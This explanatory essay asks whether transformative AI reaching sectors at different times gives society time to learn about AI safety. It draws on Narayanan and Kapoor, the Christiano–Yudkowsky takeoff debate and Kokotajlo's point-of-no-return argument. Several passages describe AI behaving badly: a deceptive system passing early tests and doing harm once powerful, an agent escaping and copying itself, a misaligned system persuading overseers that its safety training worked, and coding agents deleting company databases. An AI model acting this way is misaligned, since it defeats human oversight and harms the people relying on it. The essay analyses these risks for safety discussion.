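# Uneven arrival of transformative AI across sectors, and what it means for safety

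## What it means for AI to arrive sector by sector

Staggered arrival means that advanced AI reaches different sectors at clearly different times, such as advertising before medicine, or medicine before the armed forces. Many earlier technologies spread this way, and some writers on AI expect it to do the same. A gap between sectors matters for safety because it might give people time to learn. If AI fails first in some minor use, engineers and governments could fix the fault before anyone relies on similar systems where a failure would be disastrous. But the gap might be too short, or the dangerous uses might come first.

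### Transformative AI and general-purpose technologies

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was about to make AI risk a priority. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, later reported that most people misread the definition, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes that followed the Black Death or the two world wars.

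Transformative AI need not be good at everything. Karnofsky described three ways AI could qualify. AI systems might be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing an epoch-making technology. They might be able to do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, at a similar cost. Or surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI might become the main driver of the transition. Only the second requires AI to be competent across most of the economy, so transformative AI could appear in one laboratory or ministry while a society's offices and hospitals ran much as before.

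In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) call AI "narrowly transformative" if it changes a single domain in a practically irreversible way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. They use "transformative" for changes on the scale of electricity and "radically transformative" for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. Here, "transformative" keeps Karnofsky's meaning, which matches their "radically transformative".

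Whether AI is a general-purpose technology is a separate question. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, identify three features of such technologies: many sectors use them as an input, they have room to keep improving, and they make research in the sectors that use them more productive, so one invention leads to others. Jovanovic and Rousseau add that the improvement should keep lowering costs. Steam engines, electric motors and computers are the usual examples. Nuclear weapons changed war but don't qualify, because they aren't an input to many sectors. A technology can have all three features even if sectors adopt it at different times, and electricity took decades to change factory work.

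### From invention to diffusion

An invention affects a sector only once someone builds a product on it and others use that product. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which presents AI as a "normal technology", divides this path into four steps. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or product development, turns a method into something firms and consumers can use. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use it. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, sometimes accompanied by changes to organisations, laws and habits. In law, the four steps might be a language model, a contract-checking program built on it, one firm's decision to buy the program, and the program's spread to other firms over the following years.

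These steps take much longer in some sectors than in others. The essay compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars followed a similar loop of driving, collecting data, improving the software and driving in harder conditions. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much they could expand the driving in each round. The essay calls the obstacle a "capability-reliability gap", meaning that a system may be able to do a task long before people can rely on it to do so. Much working knowledge is also unwritten, so each sector, and sometimes each organisation, has to go through the loop for itself. The essay therefore infers that powerful AI will affect different sectors on different timescales.

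### Three kinds of staggering

Sectors can be at different stages in what AI can do, who uses it, or what changes as a result. Radiology shows how widely these three can diverge within one sector.

In radiology, AI became capable early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (first published in Works in Progress). The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 700 radiology models, by Mousa's count.

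Adoption came later and was more limited. By 2025 only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, according to Slashdot's summary of the article, and models trained on standard datasets could lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy in a new hospital.

The job losses Hinton expected have not appeared. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the average radiologist earned $571,000 that year, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. This is partly because radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, which limits how much better image-reading software can change their work. The experts in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* also point to rising demand for scans and an ageing population. Rising demand could be hiding some displacement, so the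 job figures are weak evidence that AI has had no effect. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly.

Radiology was among the first sectors AI reached if we measure arrival by test scores, but it comes behind copywriting and translation if we measure by lost jobs. The Knight essay reports substantial job losses in those two fields. A claim that AI is arriving sector by sector therefore means little unless it specifies which of these dates it refers to. The date of use usually matters most for safety, because a system causes harm where people use it and can do so well before statistics on jobs or output change.

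### The logistic curve

Use of a new technology tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve of this kind, the logistic, to the spread of hybrid seed corn across the United States, and researchers still use it widely. In its simplest form it is

share(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

where share(t) is the fraction of eventual users who have adopted by time t. The midpoint, m, is the date at which half of them have done so. The speed, k, sets the steepness of the climb.

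A common measure of how long a sector takes is the time for its share to rise from 10% to 90%. Rearranging the formula gives t = m + ln(share / (1 − share)) / k. The logarithm is about 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%, so the rise takes about 4.4/k years. That is 4.4 years if k is 1, 8.8 if k is 0.5, and 22 if k is 0.2.

Sectors are staggered when their midpoints are far apart compared with this width. If two sectors both have k = 0.5, with midpoints in 2028 and 2031, then in 2030 the first is at 73% and the second at 38%, and people living through it would see a single wave. If the second midpoint is instead in 2045, the first sector passes 90% in 2032, about eight years before the second reaches 10%.

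Hybrid corn reached some parts of the United States more than a decade before others. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that parts of Iowa had planted 10% of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. A speed of 1 on his scale meant going from 12% to 88% in four years. At that pace, a district that reached 10% in 1936 would have passed 90% in about 1940, years before those southern areas reached 10%. The South lagged partly because hybrid corn was a method of breeding rather than a finished seed, and breeders had to repeat the work for each locality. Seed companies went first to the places where they expected the most profit.

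His curves also had a ceiling, which the simple formula leaves out. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at roughly 30% to 60% of the acreage because they were not profitable on poor, dry land. Some sectors may also level off before AI is fully adopted, for similar reasons.

Two sectors can count as staggered even if little time separates their climbs. If k is 2, each climb takes only 2.2 years, so two sectors with midpoints three years apart count as staggered, but the first climb ends less than ten months before the second begins. Whether that is long enough depends on what people need to do in between.

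### Failures and responses

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Its glossary defines a malfunction as any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which includes ordinary errors. The Knight essay describes a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis in hospital patients but missed two thirds of the cases. Its developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a clue that is missing when the prediction would be useful. The tool malfunctioned, but it wasn't misaligned, because it had no conflicting aim. A misaligned system may be competent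 but pursue the wrong goal.

An alignment-critical deployment is a use of AI in which a misaligned system could cause irreversible large-scale harm or shape the AI systems that come after it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offer a workable test, under which a change is irreversible if no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Using AI to control powerful weapons could meet the first condition. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the designing and training of better ones, meets the second, because a fault in one generation could pass to the next. The term applies to individual uses, not whole sectors. If an AI company used one model both to answer billing questions and to help train its successor, only the training work would be alignment-critical.

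A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of irreversible catastrophe, that could lead people to guard against larger ones. Usage varies, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes one definition of "warning shot" that requires a global catastrophe, alongside looser terms for any event that raises concern. Its list of warning signs includes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused too little harm to measure but reinforced a tightening of safety rules that had already begun.

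Regulatory learning happens when regulators improve their rules after seeing how a technology works in practice. One tool for it is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms test products with temporary relief from some obligations. Supporters argue that officials learn things in sandboxes that they could not learn by writing rules in the abstract, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists evidence-based regulatory learning among their purposes.

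*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the route the evidence takes under the Act. Developers and users of AI systems produce it when they test their systems. National authorities and EU-level bodies then collect and filter it before it reaches the European Commission, which can adapt the rules. The new requirements then have to reach the developers, and each stage takes time.

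### Lead time

A lesson protects people only if it arrives before they need it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes timeliness one of its conditions for a useful warning shot: the event has to come before the window for an effective response closes. Lead time puts a number on that condition:

L = T_critical − T_warning − R

T_warning is the date of the early failure. R is the number of years people take to respond, from recognising the fault to changing the rules or the engineering. T_critical is the date of the first alignment-critical deployment that the response should protect. The protection is in place L years before that deployment, so a negative L means it comes too late.

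In two invented cases, a visible failure occurs in 2026 and the response takes four years, ending in 2030. In the first, the critical use begins in 2035, so L = 2035 − 2026 − 4 = 5 years. In the second, it begins in 2028, so L = 2028 − 2026 − 4 = −2 years. People respond to the same failure with equal diligence in both cases, but in the second their remedy reaches systems that have already been running for two years.

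T_critical marks the first such use, which can come long before a sector's midpoint. On a logistic curve with k = 0.5, a sector passes 1% about nine years before it reaches 50%. Where a single user could do irreversible harm, a sector-wide average can be falsely reassuring.

Whether staggered arrival makes AI safer depends on which sectors it reaches first, how fast it spreads, and whether people learn from the early cases. The order matters because early problems can serve as a warning only if they appear before AI is put to critical use. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes one path in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off runaway progress in AI itself, and another in which AI agents first spread through the economy and people learn by trial and error to handle them. The paper also suggests that deliberate investment could change which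 path the world takes.

The faster events move, the fewer years separate the two dates. If events in the first invented case ran three times as fast while the response still took four years, the nine years between warning and critical use would shrink to three, and the five-year margin would become a one-year shortfall. R is finite only if people learn from the failure. If a failure changes neither the rules nor the engineering, the next deployment is as exposed as the last, however many years separate them.

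## The view that slow, uneven adoption gives society time to learn

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known argument that society will have time to learn from AI's early failures. It appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which divides the path from invention to diffusion into four steps. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. They offer this as the median outcome and do not assign it a probability.

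The forecast in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not depend on AI progress stalling. Many people warmed to the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these readers might have misunderstood it. Neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their thesis. They argue that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society, and that many of the limits lie outside the AI system. For example, a better model cannot by itself finish a drug trial or change a liability law.

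### Speed limits from method to use

The 2025 essay describes what slows progress at each of the four steps. At the invention stage, researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, as they did in the decades when they neglected neural networks. Product development is slow wherever errors are costly, because developers can't learn quickly from real use. Some of the knowledge AI would need doesn't exist yet, and getting it would take experiments on people or organisations, which societies won't let anyone scale up quickly. Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. Diffusion can require new laws or a new way of organising work, as electrification did in factories.

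Instant access to a product removes only one of these delays. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. These figures show how far use can lag behind access, though they are too old to describe AI use in late 2026.

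Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion is slowest where mistakes matter most. For an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, they helped compile a list of about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a person will commit a crime, how risky a customer is to insure or whether a child will be maltreated. Their 2025 essay reports that in most of these uses, organisations rely on decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. Organisations rarely use more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and they do not use transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how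 it will behave in all the conditions it will meet.

Epic's sepsis tool is the essay's main example of what can go wrong. It seemed highly accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A flaw like its reliance on earlier antibiotic prescriptions is hard to catch when developers let a complex model use any variable in the records. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing methods to improve but say current ones are not good enough.

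The list suggests that organisations avoid complex models in consequential decisions, but in the sepsis case hospitals used one in a matter of life and death before anyone had found a basic fault in it. Safety may also have little to do with the list, if organisations keep using regression because newer methods predict human behaviour little better. Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that their evidence is consistent with strong safety limits, and they ask for more research on why the lags occur.

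Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption will be uneven as well as slow because each sector has to go through its own loop of using AI and improving it. The speed of each loop depends on how serious the sector's errors are and how strict its regulators are. Privacy rules separate the sectors further, because they can stop a hospital, for example, from sharing its data with an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor also give an economic reason why a single moment of mass automation is unlikely. When a task becomes cheap to automate, its value falls, and people shift to work that machines cannot yet do.

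### The case of software engineers

Software engineering is a hard test for this view because it has few regulatory barriers and its workers adopted AI exceptionally fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe the work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, execute by designing the program and writing the code, and deliver the result, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it. AI has greatly compressed the execution layer and left the other two largely unchanged.

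Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code written but only 30% more software releases. Their evidence on layoffs includes data from New York, which asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, though firms may have reasons not to tick the box. A study by Federal Reserve economists is stronger evidence, and it found that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

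The essay supports the claim that capability alone does not transform a profession. It gives weaker support to the claim that society will have time to learn, because that depends on when people start using AI, and people in software started early. The remaining limit on the speed of change is the human duty to check the work and answer for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say societies can choose to keep that duty through norms, law and policy, so the limit will hold only as long as people want it to.

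Some developers already accept code from AI agents without reviewing it. In one set of logs from volunteers, such code introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-written code. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the widely shared stories of coding agents deleting company databases as rare lapses that teach other developers to be careful. But they say nobody can yet detect whether poorly supervised use of AI in high-stakes tasks is rising, in software or elsewhere, and call this one of the most critical gaps in the data. Without that information, no one can tell whether organisations are as careful as the argument for safety requires.

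### Trust in stages

The argument for safety assumes that AI does harm when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that long before anyone gave a system consequential decisions, it "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts." A system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense would fail there. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The example answers a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such a system would never get that far, because organisations routinely adopt technology in stages.

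In terms of lead time, T_warning comes early on this view because minor uses come first, and T_critical comes late because major uses must wait for proof. But the argument also depends on lessons from one sector's failures reaching the others. Those lessons may spread slowly if each sector has to learn for itself because its knowledge is unwritten and its data private. The barriers that delay AI could therefore also lengthen the response time, R.

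A deceptive system, however, might behave well in tests and minor uses and do harm only once it had enough power, so it would pass every early stage. The essay accepts that leading models have already shown some deception, but treats it as an engineering problem. Developers have an advantage over a model because they can examine its internal workings, and they can use other AI systems to help detect deception. Defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity, would limit the damage if detection failed. The argument for staged adoption therefore depends on whether good behaviour in minor uses is evidence of good behaviour in major ones or, if it isn't, whether these other safeguards are enough.

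Narayanan and Kapoor rely on control rather than alignment to keep AI safe. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and this doesn't seem especially hard. Most of the methods are familiar from other kinds of engineering. Operators can audit a system before and during use, give it access only to what its task requires, and build in circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to want these controls anyway, because poorly controlled AI is too error-prone to be good business.

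The 2025 essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show whether the true risk is zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. The essay also names two ways in which its optimism could fail. A company might grow so large that an accident there would be a disaster for everyone, or an AI agent might escape from an obscure user and copy itself. In both cases the damage would spread beyond the use where it began.

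The guide adds a third in a note, where Narayanan and Kapoor say that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design does not remove obstacles outside the system. Automated AI research is still a difficult case for their thesis, because an AI company can use a new model to work on the next one without waiting for hospitals, courts or customers to change.

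### Sector rules, resilience and the military exception

If AI spreads at different speeds in different sectors, regulators can write rules for each sector as AI reaches it. The 2025 essay argues that companies have long raced to cut corners on safety. American steamboat and meatpacking companies did so in the nineteenth century, because much of the harm from accidents fell on other people. Such a race stops when regulators make companies pay for the harm they cause. Many of the regulators needed to oversee AI already exist, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, and others can add rules when a new problem appears, as they did for automated trading after the Flash Crash of 2010.

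The essay itself offers social media as a counterexample. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a car crash, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from recommendation algorithms is so much harder to trace that researchers still dispute the link, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This is a large concession, because in sectors that resemble social media, people could have decades of slow adoption and still learn little from them.

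The essay advises regulators not to treat whole fields as high-risk. In insurance, for example, the difference in risk between using AI to decide claims and using it to read scanned forms may be greater than the difference between insurance and another industry. The essay also says regulation would be harder if AI spread through consequential tasks before officials could intervene. As of April 2025, the authors had seen no example of that, but they named the speed of adoption as something to keep watching.

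Since nobody can foresee every failure, Narayanan and Kapoor prioritise resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. People who fear superintelligence could support all of these. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour wide access to powerful models, including models that anyone can download, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

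The essay explicitly excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that would need deeper analysis. It compares civilian AI to nuclear power, which had no arms race because accidents do their damage locally, and acknowledges that nuclear weapons did have one. Controlling weapons is among the clearest candidates for an alignment-critical deployment, so the essay's reassurance does not cover some of the most important uses of AI. Secrecy would also keep engineers in other sectors from learning from military failures.

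### Misuse without adoption

By 2026 many readers accepted the argument's economic claims but rejected its claims about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but thought its risks in cybersecurity and biology justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their reply, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that they had never used slow diffusion to argue that misuse was under control. An attacker does not have to retrain staff, redesign a workplace or satisfy a regulator. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

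Any protection that staggered arrival might offer therefore excludes a large class of harms. Suppose hospitals will not trust a certain kind of AI agent with patients until 2035, but criminals can use it to break into hospital computers in 2028. The risk of misuse then begins in 2028, however careful the hospitals are. Slow adoption can even increase the risk, because an organisation that is slow to adopt AI will probably also be slow to adopt AI-based defences. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk.

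They still oppose strict limits on who may have powerful AI. They say openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay wider access only briefly unless governments kept tightening them. They think the internet's history offers a better model. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. The response was to build safer software, pay people to report flaws and give defenders automated tools for finding them, without restricting access to computers. For biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs more than information.

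The weak point in this plan is that it relies on the government, and extra time is of little use if the government does not use it to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply describes the American record on resilience as underwhelming, and says that the federal government had yet to take concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and audits. Resilience needs many agencies and organisations to act together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict AI companies.

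### A prediction about forecasting

Most of the normal-technology thesis concerns decades and is hard to check, but one part is more precise. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. A computer wins at chess by calculating faster, but they think chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and that good human forecasters are already close to that limit. The prediction is part of their case for control, since AI will be easier to control if it is not much more capable than people who use AI.

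Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the rival scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were comparing AI with people and their tools, not with unaided brains. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, Alexander called the prediction a great test case. He had found no decisive refutation of it and expected a clear answer within two years.

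The most visible test of the prediction has been the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and an AI system came third. Forecasters on the Metaculus website then gave an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI was in the lead on 20 August. By November Alexander was citing the Cup as evidence that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. But luck plays a large part over fifty questions, and de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches.

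Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, but if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

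A third test gave a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked several AI systems level with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputed the finding in *Not So Fast* and said AI had not matched its forecasters in its work for clients, although that sample was small.

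By December 2026, AI had caught up with the best human forecasters but had not clearly passed them. The prediction still holds, but barely, and how quickly the gap closed is a reason not to be confident that AI will stop at the human level. In November, Alexander expected general models such as ChatGPT and Claude to match top humans by the end of the year, without the specialised software that the leading systems use.

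These contests measure what AI can do on well-defined questions, not how quickly people and institutions adopt it, so Narayanan and Kapoor could lose their bet on forecasting and still be right that institutions change slowly. Even the enthusiasts expect institutions to lag. De Neufville thinks that working out how to use forecasts may be harder than producing them, and Alexander doubts that better forecasts will do much to improve public policy. Individuals can move faster when no institution has to change first. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events.

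## The view that AI companies, governments and armies adopt first

Many people who worry about AI agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that hospitals and courts will be slow to change, but they don't find this reassuring. They worry most about AI companies, governments and armed forces, which could use advanced AI years before most employers do. The most dangerous uses might then begin while daily life still looked normal and there had been few failures in minor uses to learn from.

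### Would economic growth give a warning?

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted that the economy would change visibly before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Specifically, he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of about 3% a year, whereas a four-year doubling takes 19% a year and a one-year doubling takes 100%. Christiano called the future he predicted a "slow takeoff", though the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the same term for a much slower change, lasting decades or centuries, as AI Impacts points out.

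Christiano reasoned that before anyone built an extremely powerful AI, someone would build a slightly worse one that was nearly as useful. Companies would sell it, and the world would already be changing fast when the most dangerous systems appeared. He thought most technologies had developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Even in a future that passes the test, people might have little time. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, describes a scenario in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. Four years before AI output equals human output, it is only about 1% as large. If human output stays level, the whole economy grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in those four years, and by 100% in the next. A little growth in human output is enough to make this a "slow takeoff". Yet the first one-year doubling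 starts only three years after the start of the first abnormal year, when growth is 7%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in 2021 that he did not expect even this much notice. He thought growth would probably stay near normal until AI killed everyone. His explanation relied heavily on regulation. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. Rules also hold back house-building and aviation. He thought merely clever AI would change little in these sectors, and the first AI to transform them would be powerful enough to get round the rules. In one example, a company has technology good enough for a true self-driving car, but that technology ends the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

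Yudkowsky also expected AI to cross a threshold beyond which each improvement led to a larger one. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last but keeps growing if it is 1.001 times. Christiano replied that a system that could improve itself enormously in a day would have been preceded by one that could do so in a month. He also thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to let AI improve its factories, solar panels and robots.

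In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, tested the claim about regulation by going through the American economy sector by sector. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, robotic factories are legal, and companies can build new ones wherever the rules are most favorable. Warehouses, farm machinery and sales are also fairly open to automation, and almost no rules govern how companies write software. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice. Shulman thought that very capable AI could more than double GDP through sectors and workarounds like these, even if other sectors held it back.

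Yudkowsky objected that this forecast left out the blunders people make in real history, such as not fencing off new cities for robotic cars when they could have. Shulman answered that past growth already reflects a normal rate of blunders. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for some sectors than others. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a summary of an economist's argument, lists housing, energy, transport and health as sectors where rules may limit what AI can do. The cost of clinical trials, for instance, has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient.

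Shulman lists enough open sectors that a complete absence of economic warning looks unlikely. But like Yudkowsky, he expected that AI broadly matching human abilities would, in less than a year, set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better and better successors.

### Power can shift before output grows

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that GDP growth is the wrong thing to watch. He was more interested in the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. It could come well before any catastrophe, perhaps when a company deploys a misaligned system or even when it finishes training one.

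AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but through different abilities and after different delays. In symbols:

T_growth = C_growth + D_growth

T_no-return = C_no-return + D_no-return

Each C is the date when AI gains the necessary abilities, and each D is the delay before those abilities take effect. Kokotajlo saw no reason to expect the two sums to be equal. He thought the point of no return would probably come first.

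One reason for expecting this is cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, whereas a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single brilliant adviser. Economic change also takes longer because new products need designs, tests and factories, while Hernán Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico. A misaligned system might not even need a conquest if it could persuade the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that anyone asking for more safeguards was paranoid. Rival states might also keep their best AI to themselves, so that it had little effect on growth.

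Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until about 1850. The example shows that power can shift before growth speeds up, but one case can't show how often this happens, and Kokotajlo himself called the analogy far from perfect. Christiano was not persuaded, and pointed out that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy a system widely in the months or years before a much better one existed.

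Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return rather than by GDP. He asked whether smaller failures would come first, how worried people would be, how much AI systems would differ from one another, how many projects would be near the frontier, and how strange the world would have become. In one of his scenarios, there are many warning shots and everyone is alarmed by the time the dangerous system appears, although economic growth has not yet changed. An early point of no return therefore doesn't have to come as a surprise, and people might see several years of failures and still run out of time to respond.

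### The most aggressive adopters

Kokotajlo later led the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario describing how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence within a few years. In the summer of 2025, the group responded directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

The AI Futures Project first objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most careful adopters. It argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, so evidence from careful ones is a poor guide to how soon AI will matter. A hospital that wanted a sepsis-prediction tool had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its computers and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can simply ask ChatGPT for a second opinion on a treatment plan. Language models are so general and easy to talk to that workers can adopt them without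 their institutions, and often do so against company policy.

The AI Futures Project supported this with figures available by mid-2025. One 2024 study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in one year. In a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 62% of respondents already used AI to help them code and another 14% planned to start soon.

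These figures count anyone who uses AI for the purpose, however rarely, so they are compatible with an estimate cited by Narayanan and Kapoor that generative AI took up at most 3.5% of working hours in August 2024. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance. In April 2025, for example, several news outlets reported that AI might have determined President Trump's tariff rates, because leading chatbots recommended the same odd formula when asked. The government denied it, but if the reports were right, a short chatbot session affected world trade.

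A doctor who checks a plan with ChatGPT still makes the decision, so this kind of use is rarely alignment-critical. But unofficial use can make it harder to learn from failures. If a hospital doesn't know that its doctors consult a chatbot, it has no reason to record the chatbot's mistakes, and regulators never hear of them. The public learned of lawyers' heavy use of ChatGPT mainly when some of them cited cases that did not exist.

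The reply also challenges the idea that organisations will trust AI in stages. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a system that takes commands too literally will fail in minor uses and never reach important ones. In July 2025 Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update that included an instruction to avoid political correctness. xAI took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. Around the same time, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including xAI. Signing a contract doesn't mean the Pentagon has deployed a system, and it may test systems more carefully than X does. Still, xAI won military business despite a very public failure in a minor use.

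### Three adopters

Most of the AI Futures Project's case depends only on adoption by AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. The group accepts that adoption will face more obstacles in industry, where firms may have to build robots and refit factories. It also expects some institutions to resist AI for as long as they can, but doubts that those institutions will matter much.

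The evidence for early adoption is uneven across the three. For government, the AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. That figure does not show whether they used it for routine tasks, such as drafting emails, or for more consequential ones, such as drafting laws. For the military, the evidence is the $800 million in contracts, which came more than a year earlier than similar contracts in *AI 2027*. The contracts show that the Pentagon wanted the technology, but not that it had given AI any control over weapons.

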